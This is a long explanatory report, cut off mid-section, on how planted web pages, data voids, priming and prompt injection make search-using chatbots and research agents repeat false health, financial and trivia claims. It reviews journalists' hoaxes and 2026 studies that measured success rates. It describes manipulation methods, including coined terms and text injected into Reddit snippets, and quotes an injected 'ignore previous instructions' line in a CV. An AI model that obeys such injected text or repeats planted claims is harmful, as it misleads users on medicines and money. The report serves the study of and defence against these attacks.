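# Manipulating chatbots into giving false information with simple text, and the defences against it

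## How does a chatbot put an answer together, and where can outsiders' text enter?

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. People can make such a chatbot give false answers without breaking into anything. Some publish a web page or leave a forum comment and wait for the chatbot to read it. Others build their own chatbot on a company's model and write the falsehoods into its instructions in ordinary English. The result may be as minor as a bad restaurant tip or as serious as bad advice about a medicine or an investment, and the person who receives it often has little sign that anything is wrong.

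### Training and context

A model answers from what it learned in training and from its context, which is all the text it reads before answering. What it learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and stays fixed until the developer trains the model again. Much of the context comes from the operator, the person or company that sets up a chatbot on top of a model. The operator writes system instructions, which the model reads first and the user usually cannot see. The model then reads the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents that the software has fetched.

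In its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) gives an example of a chatbot's context, the text the model receives. The context contains an instruction to be a helpful and concise financial assistant, two questions about a company's accounts, the answer to the first question, and two documents of financial results. The model receives instructions and data through the same channel, and NIST attributes many of the security weaknesses of such systems to this.

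A model's knowledge from training goes out of date, and models sometimes make things up. A common remedy for both is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents that match the question and the model writes its answer from them. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic form in two steps. First, a retriever converts the question Q and every document T in a collection into lists of numbers, computes a similarity score S(Q, T) for each document, and keeps the k documents with the highest scores. The model then produces its answer from Q and those k documents. The score measures only how closely a document matches the question, so a false document on the right subject can score as high as a true one. Chatbots that search the web use a search engine as the retriever, which helps somewhat because search engines also weigh signs of a page's quality. Google,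 which calls the technique "grounding", builds its AI answers on the same ranking systems as its ordinary results.

### One question, followed through

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) imagine a parent who asks a chatbot, "Is the 'Ulvexa' supplement safe for my child?" Ulvexa is a hoax. The seller chose the name because nothing online mentioned it, then published a few pages praising the supplement.

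The chatbot first decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a developer documentation page, Claude answers directly when a request draws on stable knowledge such as basic science, and searches when the answer is recent, changeable or outside its training data. Operators can encourage or discourage searching through the system instructions, and can limit it to approved sites. Ulvexa will not be in any model's training data, so the parent's question leads to a search.

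The chatbot then writes search queries, which rarely use the user's own words. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes how the system rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, looks at the results, and may then send more specific ones. Google calls its version "query fan-out". A question about a lawn full of weeds, for example, might lead to separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. The parent's question might lead to searches about Ulvexa's ingredients, side effects and use in children.

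For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put questions to four ChatGPT settings between late March and late July 2026, and recorded the search queries by reading the data the service streams back while it works. GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast setting, issued 1.45 queries per answer on average. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a slower one, issued 11.8, usually over several rounds. The later rounds were narrower, with more than half of their queries naming a particular website to search. In the three newer settings, no recorded query matched the user's wording exactly, so someone who plants a page cannot know the exact query the chatbot will send to the search engine. This hardly matters for a made-up name such as Ulvexa, since any sensible query about it will contain the name.

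The search engine then returns its results. Some systems give the model only a snippet, a short extract from each result, while others give it the full page. Anthropic's basic version puts every search result into the context, but in a newer one Claude writes a small program that filters the results before they go in. Jiang and colleagues counted about 23 candidate pages per answer for GPT-5.5 Instant and about 74 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The parent's chatbot finds a handful of pages, all written by the seller.

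The system then selects which of the candidate pages to rely on. Counting supporting pages that the user may not see listed separately, GPT-5.5 Instant cited 6.5 pages per answer and GPT-5.4 Thinking cited 7.8, although the slower Thinking setting gathered three times as many. The sources also vary a good deal. When Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Instant the same question twenty times, it retrieved 132 different pages on average, and nearly half of those turned up only once. Two parents with the same question about a well-covered supplement could easily get answers from different sources, but for Ulvexa the system has no other pages to select.

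Finally, the model writes a single answer and attaches citations. In Anthropic's system, a citation gives the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. A reader can use it to trace a claim, but the source may be the seller's own page. OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and advises users to open the source. Guerra and colleagues think this format makes the problem worse than it was with ordinary search. A page of search results for Ulvexa would have looked odd because it listed obscure sites and no hospital or regulator, but a parent who reads one confidently worded paragraph with a few links doesn't see that.

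A planted text can succeed at some of these stages and fail at others, so researchers measure them separately. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) distinguishes exposure (the planted text reaches the system), citation (the answer links to the page containing it) and mention (the answer names what the text promotes). The paper studies deep-research agents, which run many searches on one question and write a report with citations. These agents go through the same stages as the parent's chatbot, but many times.

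### Three entrances for false text

Each part of the context has a different author, and each gives false text a way in.

The operator controls the system instructions. Model developers commonly rent out their models over the internet, and whoever builds a chatbot on one can tell it in a few sentences what to be and how to answer. If those instructions are dishonest, they deceive the chatbot's users. Researchers used this method to make chatbots give false health advice. It requires no skill beyond writing, but it reaches only the people who use that chatbot. An outsider would have to break in to change the instructions of someone else's chatbot.

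The user controls the question. Suppose the parent had asked how much Ulvexa to give now that paediatricians have approved it. The approval is fictitious, but it is now in the context, and the model may treat it as true. Outsiders can't type into the text box, but they can influence what users type, a tactic Guerra and colleagues call priming. In their scenario, the seller joins a forum for parents, claims that only Ulvexa helped their child, and urges the others to look it up. The parents then bring the seller's word to the chatbot and think the search was their own idea.

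Anyone who can publish online controls some of the text that a chatbot might retrieve, whether it is a whole website, a Reddit comment or an edit to a Wikipedia article. The attacker whom Zhang and colleagues describe uses only the ordinary functions of public sites. This attacker can run searches to see which pages keep coming up, but controls neither the search engine nor the model. NIST calls control over such published content "resource control" and lists it separately from control over the model or its training data. The conditions for a page to be used are modest. Google uses a page for its AI answers only if the page is in its search index, and a site must admit OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages, to appear in ChatGPT's results.

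Much of the research on poisoned retrieval concerns closed collections, such as a company's internal documents, and assumes the attacker can add a file. Lu and colleagues state this assumption openly. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is a large assumption for a well-guarded collection, but on the open web an attacker can ordinarily add a page. A web page can also reach the users of every chatbot that searches the web, which dishonest system instructions cannot. In one experiment, a single page about eating hot dogs was enough to get false information into chatbot answers.

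### Data voids and generative engine optimisation

A published page on a crowded subject has to compete with thousands of others to be retrieved. The easiest way to avoid that competition is to find a subject that has none. A data void is a search topic with little or no reliable material. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) described the problem for ordinary search engines, years before chatbots searched the web. A search engine can only rank the pages that exist, so a poor page will rank first if there are no good ones.

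Golebiewski and boyd give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, Texas, which has roughly 500 inhabitants. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather and property sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Hardly anyone had searched for the name. Golebiewski and boyd judged that a person could reach the first page for it with some new content and a little optimisation.

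Voids can also open suddenly, as happened after a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, also in Texas, in November 2017. Searches for the town jumped from almost nothing, and people with a political agenda used Twitter and Reddit to link the killer to the left-wing Antifa movement while reliable reports were still scarce. Ulvexa belongs to another type that Guerra and colleagues describe, in which the manipulator coins a term, creating the void and its contents at the same time.

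Where good material is plentiful, a manipulator can instead add text to a page that search engines already return. Zhang and colleagues study this route, which depends on user-generated content, meaning pages such as forum threads and wikis that the public can add to.

In either case the wording of the text may matter. Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, is the practice of writing and placing web content so that AI answers use or cite it, much as search engine optimisation aims for a high place in search results. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which authoritative language, quotations, citations and statistics affected whether a source appeared in an answer. GEO is not dishonest in itself, and a shop with accurate pages may use it as readily as the seller of Ulvexa. Google tells website owners that many of these "hacks" do not work in its search, and that producing pages for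 every variant of a query to manipulate its AI responses breaks its spam policy. This advice covers only Google's products, and Google has an interest in discouraging people from trying.

### What planted content is not

Planted content is text published so that a chatbot will find it and repeat its claims. People often confuse it with three other problems that have different causes.

Models sometimes invent facts unprompted, which is usually called hallucination. A model without web search might make up a description of Ulvexa, whereas a model that repeats the seller's page accurately reports a false source. Retrieval can reduce hallucination, though Lu and colleagues note that it does not eliminate it. Retrieval also adds the seller's page to the text the model reads.

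Attackers can also corrupt the training data. NIST describes how they might buy expired web domains that appear on a published list of training material and replace the content. Whatever a model learns from such text becomes part of its parameters, whereas content planted on web pages for a chatbot to retrieve does not change them. Planted content can take effect as soon as a search engine has indexed it, without any retraining, and the claim is no longer in the chatbot's context once the chatbot stops retrieving the page. Researchers call both methods "poisoning", which can obscure the difference.

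The confusion with prompt injection matters most, because it leads people to expect too much of the defences. Prompt injection is text in a document that gives the model commands. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model has no inherent way to tell the recruiter's instruction from the candidate's, and may obey the candidate's. Khodayari (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, confirmed 15,300 instances of such text in a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses, about 70 percent of them in parts of the page that a browser does not display.

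A planted page can mislead a chatbot without containing a command. The seller can state, in plain view, that Ulvexa is safe for children. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would be exposed to this, because it would use the false statement as data.

*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) shows that a small model trained to find hostile instructions in retrieved text can miss false claims. The model caught 99.4 percent of the attacks in a held-out test, though those attacks came from the same generator as the training examples. It flagged only two of 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a public benchmark whose passages contain false facts but no commands. A filter that looks for telltale phrases flagged none. False claims may still be detectable, since Rai never trained the model to look for them. But screening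 sources for commands does not check whether they are true, and Rai recommends a separate layer for factual consistency.

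## How did a single false web page change what chatbots said?

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, wrote the page about hot dogs and described the results in a BBC article in February 2026. Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation, had told him that anyone could change the answers of ChatGPT and Google's AI by publishing one article on almost any website. In a May 2026 interview for On Point's radio broadcast *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, Germain recalled that he had found this hard to believe and decided to try it.

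### A championship that never took place

Germain spent about twenty minutes writing "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and put it on his personal website, which gets little traffic and which he compares to a business card. The article described competitive hot-dog eating as popular among technology reporters and ranked them by their results at the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which does not exist. Germain gave himself first place with seven and a half hot dogs. He filled the other places with invented reporters and real ones who had given him permission.

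Within 24 hours, the Gemini app, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above its search results) were repeating the ranking as fact. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's answers followed the page's wording almost exactly. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim.

The chatbots' answers changed within a day, which suggests that they retrieved the false page from the web rather than learning it in training. Landymore's *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* also attributes the change to a web search. Gizmodo instead suggests that companies scrape the web indiscriminately and feed what they find into their models.

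At first, the chatbots sometimes added that the ranking might be a joke, depending on when and how someone asked. Germain then added a line to the page saying that it was not satire, and these warnings seemed to stop. If the line caused the change, the chatbots were relying on the word of a suspicious page's own author. But Germain did not compare the two versions side by side, and ChatGPT can retrieve quite different pages when asked the same question twice, so some of the change may have been due to chance.

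He also wrote a page about the traffic police who are best at hula-hooping. He invented the officers, their police departments and the reasons for their fame. After the BBC had published the hot-dog story, Kendra Pierre-Louis interviewed him for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* and typed the phrase into Google during the recording. The AI Overview named Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who directs traffic with hoops, and Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami, who keeps three hoops spinning while she works.

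The two tests prove that one page on an obscure site can be enough to change what chatbots say, and that the person who writes it needs no technical skill. They give little evidence of how often this works. Germain had only two pages, and to estimate a rate he would have needed many topics, repeated questions and a count of the failures. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of ten invented topics, reports that 32.4 percent of 2,100 answers cited a planted post.

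Germain also chose questions that only his own page could answer. Gizmodo checked Google's search statistics for the hot-dog topic and found that practically nobody had ever searched for it.

Claude's result is hard to interpret. Its search may never have returned the page, or Claude may have read the page and discounted it. Only the second would be a sign of resistance. Gizmodo's report does not establish which happened, and a test that records only the final answer cannot distinguish them.

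### The update approved over pizza

Ray had already run her own test, which she describes in *The AI Slop Loop*. In January 2026, she published an AI-written article on her blog about a Google "core update", the company's term for a broad change to how it ranks pages. No such update had taken place. To make the story easy to recognise, she added that Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza".

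Within 24 hours AI Overviews repeated the claim that there had been a core update in January, although it appeared only on Ray's site. When she asked about the pizza, the AI Overview repeated that false detail too and connected it to a real episode that she hadn't written about. In 2024 Google's AI had struggled with questions about pizza, and had told one person to add glue to keep the cheese from sliding off.

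ChatGPT also repeated the story, but noted that the announcement did not match Google's formal communications. This doubt was more useful than the earlier suspicion of a joke because it rested on a comparison with another source. A chatbot can check a claimed core update against Google's own announcements, but there is no official record of hot-dog eating among journalists to check.

Ray wondered whether her site had an advantage because many other sites link to it and it is well known in her field. Germain's site had no such reputation, but his page worked just as quickly, so reputation is a less likely explanation, although two pages on different subjects are weak evidence.

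Ray deleted the article after people told her they had seen the false news in their feeds and on sites that copy other people's posts. Deleting the original does not remove the copies, and copying may also explain an earlier case. Some months before, the AI search engine Perplexity had given her an answer about a "Perspective" core update of September 2025, citing two agency blogs. That update was also fictitious, though nobody had invented it as a test. Ray believes it originated in an AI-written article and that other automated sites copied the story until it had enough citations to look established. She calls this a working theory and has not traced the copying step by step. When she wrote her essay in 2026, chatbots were still presenting the update as fact.

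### Later attempts and corrections

An AI error led Jon Goodey, who also works in search optimisation, to run an experiment similar to Ray's. The AI he uses to draft his newsletter had invented a Google core update for March 2026. Goodey noticed the error but published it on LinkedIn anyway to see whether anyone would object. Search Engine Journal's *SEO Test Shows It's Trivial To Rank Misinformation On Google* reports that his article reached the first page of Google's results for "Google March update 2026" and that AI Overviews presented the update as fact. Several websites then published long articles about the update, including technical details they had made up, and only a few of Goodey's readers disputed the story.

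Goodey's article ranked well in Google's ordinary search results, and the AI Overview then made matters worse by presenting a doubtful result as fact. His case complicates what search experts told Germain, which was that tricks this basic would not have worked on ordinary search engines.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title by publishing an article that put her first in a later contest in Paris. The chatbot still named Germain as champion, though he could not remember whether she had used Google or ChatGPT. He thinks the most likely reason is that more pages repeated his claim by then: his own, a few blog posts, and the BBC article, which also explained that the claim was false. If he is right, an article exposing a hoax can make a chatbot more likely to keep repeating it instead of a rival claim. It also means that Notopoulos was no longer writing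 into a data void, because Germain and the people who wrote about him had filled it.

Germain says the hot-dog claim lasted for weeks. But when Gizmodo asked Google which tech journalists could eat the most hot dogs, the AI Overview replied that none were known for it. After further questions, it mentioned a misinformation case but would not name the journalist. ChatGPT first made up a list of hypothetical champions, headed by the veteran reporter Kara Swisher. When asked for real information, it linked to Germain's page and dismissed the story as coming from a single misleading or humorous source.

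Yet on 24 February The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the trick still worked on AI Overviews. In late May the host of On Point put the question to Google on air, and the AI answer described the story as a deliberate internet hoax and cited Germain. Small differences in wording or timing could explain these mixed results. The correction may have come from Google's engineers, whom Germain had alerted, or from the many articles about the hoax that the system could now retrieve. It did not immediately extend to the claim about hula-hooping police, which appeared in an AI Overview after the BBC's article came out.

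Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* describes a June 2026 error by the search engine's AI feature about a much better-known subject, the US president. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, traces the story to a Reddit group whose members fabricated it. A data void can be as narrow as a single odd question about a famous person. Reliable writing about Trump is plentiful, but before the hoax hardly anyone had a reason to write about him and rabies.

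Chatbots seem to do better when a false story competes with real reporting. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, wrote 30 questions based on narratives pushed by China, Iran and Russia. One narrative was that Ukraine, not Russia, had damaged a historic Ukrainian monastery. NPR judged that the chatbots handled the questions "surprisingly well". News organisations were also covering these current events, so a chatbot that searched for them had a good chance of finding an accurate account.

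### Gummies, hair clinics and gold

Germain's joke ranking imitated a format that companies already use in earnest. He told Scientific American about a study of ChatGPT's answers to requests for the best product of some kind. About 44 percent of the answers cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company above its competitors. His investigation also found examples in health and finance.

In one of Germain's examples, an AI answer repeated a company's false claim that the cannabis gummies it sells are "free from side effects". He probably had the same case in mind when he told On Point about a supplement company that dismissed serious health concerns about its products, which led the AI to call them completely safe. Of his examples, this is the closest to the Ulvexa scenario.

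The second example was one of bias. Harpreet Chatha, who runs a search optimisation consultancy, showed Germain what Google's AI returned for "best hair transplant clinics in Turkey". Landymore reports that the information came straight from press releases distributed through paid services, which publish more or less what the customer pays for. The clinics may be good, but a person choosing a surgeon would reasonably assume that someone independent had compared them, and no one had.

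The third example was a search for the best "gold IRA" companies. An IRA is an American retirement account with tax advantages, and these companies sell a version that holds gold. Here too, Gizmodo reports, the answer drew on press releases promoting the companies it ranked highly. Germain also mentions sponsored articles as a source of financial answers. Sellers who write rankings of gold IRA companies are likely to favour their own, and unlikely to question whether a retirement account should hold gold.

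These examples show better than the hot-dog page why the problem matters, but they are weaker evidence that a web page caused a chatbot's answer. Germain had not planted anything, so he could not compare the answers before and after. He could see what an answer contained and where it came from, but he had to infer what the publisher intended. Companies put out press releases long before chatbots existed, and some of these may have been aimed at ordinary search engines. He also did not measure how often the answers appeared or whether anyone acted on them.

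The publisher's intention makes little difference to users who don't see the press release. Landymore cites a finding from Germain's article that people are 58 percent less likely to click on a link when an AI Overview appears above it. Most people who saw the clinic ranking would therefore not have seen the press release behind it.

### A disease that does not exist

A similar experiment with health information began two years before the hot-dog experiment. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text from the internet ends up in a chatbot's answers. She invented "bixonimania", a condition of sore eyes and discoloured eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two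 preprints (research papers posted online before other scientists have reviewed them) about it in early 2024.

Anyone who read the preprints would have realised they were fake. Osmanovic Thunström described the clues in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and neither his university nor its city exists. According to the methods section, the entire paper and its fifty patients were made up. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain from *The Simpsons*.

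In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Germain's page had looked like a sincere article, especially after he denied that it was satire. The bixonimania preprints contained open statements that they were fake, but the chatbots still treated the condition as real. They may have used only a title, an abstract or a snippet and missed those statements, but the experiment did not record which text they had used.

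Chatbots gave some of these answers to people who asked about bixonimania by name, as in the hot-dog championship example. They gave others to people who asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström found that a chatbot given the symptoms would first suggest real conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. A patient who had never heard of the invented disease could therefore still be told about it, even though the subject has plenty of genuine medical literature.

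She had designed the experiment around training data, in particular Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. But Copilot was describing the disease within weeks of the first blog post, which suggests that retrieval was at least partly responsible. Later answers could have come from training data or retrieval, and there was no way to tell which from the experiment.

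Human experts made the same mistake in a peer-reviewed article that cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes the article made the chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, which is plausible, though she did not measure it. The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the article in March 2026, and the preprint server has taken down both preprints.

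### What Google and OpenAI replied

When Germain contacted Google and OpenAI in February, both said they knew about the problem and were working on it. Google pointed out that hardly anyone would ask which technology journalist eats the most hot dogs. It said that data voids can lead to lower-quality results and that it was "working to stop AI Overviews showing up in these cases". Germain recalls that OpenAI's reply was similar.

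Ray does not accept data voids as an excuse. She argues that AI Overviews had been running for nearly two years by then, and that promising future work is a poor response when hundreds of millions of people already use the product. Google could fairly respond that a wrong answer does no harm if nobody asks the question, which is true of the hot dog example.

That explanation is less convincing for the commercial examples. Many people search for hair transplants and retirement accounts, and search engines can find plenty of pages about them. But independent material is scarce because so many of those pages come from companies with something to sell. A system that withheld AI answers only when it found few pages would have blocked Germain's championship claim, but might well have let through the claims from clinics and gold companies. In May, Google stated explicitly that its spam rules also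 cover manipulation of its AI answers, and Germain told On Point that he found someone breaking them the same day.

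## How often does planted content reach the answer in controlled tests?

Germain and Ray showed that a single planted page can work, but neither set out to count the failures. Two research teams did so in 2026. Guerra and colleagues put 56 pages of harmless nonsense on the live web and recorded how often three chatbots picked them up. Zhang and colleagues altered search results on their way to a research agent, without publishing anything, to test whether a sentence added to a popular Reddit thread would appear in the agent's report. Both teams got a figure of about 31 percent, but the match is a coincidence because they counted different things.

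### Fifty-six invented claims

Two members of the first team drafted 90 short claims about business, health, law, politics and technology. Their colleagues removed any that could harm someone who came across the page, including one about a made-up medical regimen. They also asked ChatGPT about each subject to check that a web search turned up little or nothing. After these checks, 56 claims remained.

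ChatGPT then wrote a page of 700 to 1,000 words for each claim, and two of the researchers checked the result. Every page contained a few names, phrases or facts that existed nowhere else, so the team could recognise its own material in a chatbot's answer. A page about the colour of small aircraft, for example, credited the research to a Professor Benji Nato.

The claims covered five kinds of data void, which Golebiewski and boyd had described for ordinary search engines. One kind opens around breaking news, as with Sutherland Springs, and another is created when a manipulator coins a term, as with Ulvexa. For breaking news, the team attached silly claims to real, harmless events, such as the claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. One coined term was "algorithmic sanctuary zones", supposedly places free of sensors and automated decisions.

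Outdated terms leave a void because people may keep searching for an old expression after others have stopped writing about it. "Heart balm actions" were once lawsuits over emotional harm, and the team's page redefined the phrase as a kind of emotional-security claim for pregnant women. With fragmented concepts, the manipulator gives a well-known idea an unfamiliar name, as when two-factor authentication became "dual-proof login", so that a search for the name misses the established material.

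Problematic queries are loaded questions that assume a conspiracy is real. One of the team's questions was why governments are using 5G towers to push people into rural areas. Serious sources often haven't answered such questions, which leaves little competition for anyone who has.

For each claim, the researchers wrote a short question containing the key terms, assuming that someone had already primed the user with them. They put neutral, excited and sceptical versions of each question to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which gave 504 answers (56 claims × 3 versions × 3 chatbots). They repeated the questions daily and took the final count 25 days after publication, by which time more than 80 percent of the claims were giving the same outcome as the day before on every chatbot.

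An answer counted as a success for the manipulator if it cited the page (144 answers), repeated its contents without a link (5), or only listed the page among its sources (7). Together these made up 156 of 504 answers, or 31.0 percent. This definition is generous because it includes answers that passed on the claim with a warning, as about a quarter of those that cited or repeated a page did. However, only one page supported each claim, and the answers were unlikely to contain the material by chance. When the team tried 23 of the neutral questions on ChatGPT before publishing the pages, 17 answers denied the claim and six connected it to a real concept.

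### An old website, a new one and an unannounced one

The site hosting the page influenced the result most. Guerra and colleagues put 20 of the pages on a website more than six years old, which other sites linked to and Google indexed automatically. They put another 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google by hand. The last 15 went on new sites that they did not submit to any search engine, to see whether any would find them.

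| Chatbot | Old, established site | New site, submitted to Google | New site, not submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47 of 60 (78%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 0 of 45 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 23 of 60 (38%) | 27 of 63 (43%) | 0 of 45 |
| Sonar Pro | 31 of 60 (52%) | 19 of 63 (30%) | 0 of 45 |
| All three | 101 of 180 (56%) | 55 of 189 (29%) | 0 of 135 |

The zeros in the last column probably aren't evidence of the chatbots' judgement, since 25 days may have been too short for search engines to find these pages. Submitting a page by hand is easy, so the rate without the unsubmitted pages, 42.3 percent, is a better guide to what a manipulator can expect with minimal effort.

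In the team's statistical model, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 17.5 times the average for a page on the established site and 3.4 times the average for a page on a new but submitted site. These ratios look larger than they should because the average includes the unsubmitted pages, which never succeeded, and this greatly lowers it. The plain comparison of 56 percent with 29 percent is easier to interpret.

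The chatbots also differed a good deal from one another. Gemini repeated pages from the established site more than five times as often as pages from the new ones, while ChatGPT repeated pages from the new sites slightly more often. The statistical model could not detect this difference because it assumed that a site's standing has the same effect on every chatbot. The ChatGPT result may not mean much by itself, since the two groups of sites carried different claims, but it suggests that an established website isn't necessary with every chatbot. This fits Germain's experience with his personal site.

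It is also unclear why the established site did better, because its age, links and indexing all changed together. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects.

### Breaking news and conspiracies

Claims attached to recent events succeeded most often, in 44 of 90 answers (49 percent), and those on conspiracy questions least often, in 19 of 99 (19 percent). Only these two rates differed from the average by more than chance would explain. The success rate was 33 percent for coined terms, 29 percent for outdated terms and 27 percent for fragmented concepts.

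Guerra and colleagues suggest that search engines favour recent pages and that a real event makes a false claim attached to it more plausible, whereas a loaded question may make the chatbot more cautious. They present this as a hypothesis, and their results only partly support it. Of the 19 successes for conspiracy questions, 15 came from three odd claims about business, such as the claim that companies allocate their marketing budgets by rating how excited the team is. The other four came from a claim that large technology companies are building a "global control grid" in the name of AI governance. The story about 5G towers failed all nine times, even though it was on the established site. Chatbots may be much more likely to repeat a claim that is merely strange than one that resembles a well-known conspiracy theory, but eleven claims are too few to tell.

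How often planted content reached the answer varied widely from claim to claim. A page about green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi got into all nine answers, while a page about the return of infrared file transfer between phones got into none, although it was also on the established site. After the researchers accounted for everything they had varied, differences between claims made up nearly 37 percent of the remaining variation, so the 504 answers are much weaker evidence than 504 separate experiments would be. The wording of the page does not seem to be the main cause of these differences, since features that earlier research had linked to citation had no large effect here.

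### A sceptical question and a different chatbot

Asking a more sceptical question did little to keep the planted page out of the answer. The page got into 34 percent of answers to excited questions, 31 percent of answers to neutral ones and 28 percent of answers to sceptical ones. The choice of chatbot also made little difference, with rates of 33 percent for Gemini and 30 percent for each of the other two.

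Small differences like these could be due to chance, but a study can also be too small to detect a real difference. The team therefore ran equivalence tests, which estimate how large an effect the data can rule out. The tests ruled out any tone or chatbot doubling or halving the odds of success relative to the average, but they could not rule out all smaller effects. Starting from a rate of 31 percent, halving the odds would mean roughly 18 percent and doubling them roughly 47 percent, so a difference that users would care about is still possible.

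Tone probably mattered so little because a sceptic still has to type "dual-proof login", and the search engine then returns the same page it would return to an enthusiast. Scepticism can change what the model does with the page afterwards, but this study still counts a doubtful answer as a success if it cites the page.

In a follow-up test, adding two more phrases from the planted page to the neutral questions also raised the success rate, from 31 to 39 percent. A manipulator therefore gains something by teaching people more of the page's vocabulary. Asking the chatbot to prioritise newer discussions raised the rate only to 34 percent and had no effect on ChatGPT.

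The result for the choice of chatbot needs more qualification, because *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found very large differences among 13 models. The researchers wrote 44 questions inviting a recommendation about health, finance, law or consumer technology, and slipped false results in among the real ones from Google. Another model then judged whether each answer recommended what the false results promoted. Across six forms of the attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in none of 264 attempts, GPT-5.4-mini in 0.8 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash, which was also in the other study, in 31.4 percent.

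These findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues made sure that the false results reached the model and counted recommendations, whereas Guerra and colleagues counted any appearance of the page, even if the answer was hesitant about it. The models in the larger test also had genuine search results to use, and in a data void there are none. The choice of chatbot may therefore have little effect on whether a planted page appears in the answer but a large effect on whether the answer endorses it. Guerra and colleagues did not test Claude, so nobody knows how it would have handled their 56 pages.

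### The same few Reddit threads

All of this concerns people who ask about the planted claim by name. Most people looking for a restaurant or an antivirus program have no name in mind, and plenty has already been written about both. Zhang and colleagues studied that situation.

They put together 176 questions on 11 topics, including cancelling an internet contract with Comcast, Mexican food near Austin, dating apps for divorced men over 50, and which cryptocurrency to buy. Each topic had 11 to 33 questions, most of them rewordings of one another. The team ran all the questions through three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The agents research in different ways, but here they all searched Google and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024.

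At first the researchers changed nothing and only watched. Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages that the agents retrieved were user-generated, and more than half of those were on Reddit. Many of them also came up again and again. The researchers define the recurrence of a page as the share of a topic's questions for which the agent retrieves it:

recurrence = questions that lead to the page ÷ all questions on the topic

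OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all eleven versions of a question comparing a Roomba with a Dyson (a recurrence of 1). STORM retrieved 163 user-generated pages that each appeared for at least two questions on the same topic, while Co-STORM retrieved 54 and OmniThink 40. STORM had 48 such pages for the Comcast topic alone. A manipulator therefore only needs to find a page that the agent retrieves for many phrasings of a question and add a comment to it, without guessing how people will phrase the question or what queries the agent will write.

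The team put the same 176 questions to two commercial agents. It could not observe their searches, so it counted the citations in their finished reports. Google's Gemini Deep Research cited user-generated pages in 623 of its 5,157 citations, or 12.1 percent. OpenAI Deep Research did so in 3 of 748, or 0.4 percent. Gemini also cited some pages repeatedly, including one video about cancelling Comcast's Xfinity service that it cited in answer to 19 questions.

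On this evidence, Gemini looks much more exposed than OpenAI's agent. But an agent can be influenced by a page it doesn't cite. OpenAI's low figure could mean that its agent rarely retrieves Reddit threads, or that it retrieves them but tends not to cite them, and the second would offer less protection.

### Thirteen added words

To test an actual attack, Zhang and colleagues placed a program between each open-source agent and the search engine. For each topic, they picked the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often. When that page appeared in the results, the program added about 13 words to the end of its snippet, which was typically about 25 words long. The added words recommended something fictitious, such as a restaurant in Austin called Sol Azteca. One of Co-STORM's reports described Sol Azteca as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread, in the same paragraph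 as several real restaurants.

For each run the researchers recorded whether the agent received the altered text (exposure), cited the page (citation) and named the fictitious restaurant, app or coin (mention). An agent can cite the thread without naming the restaurant. No report named the fictitious item without exposure, which makes the arithmetic simple:

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention, given exposure)

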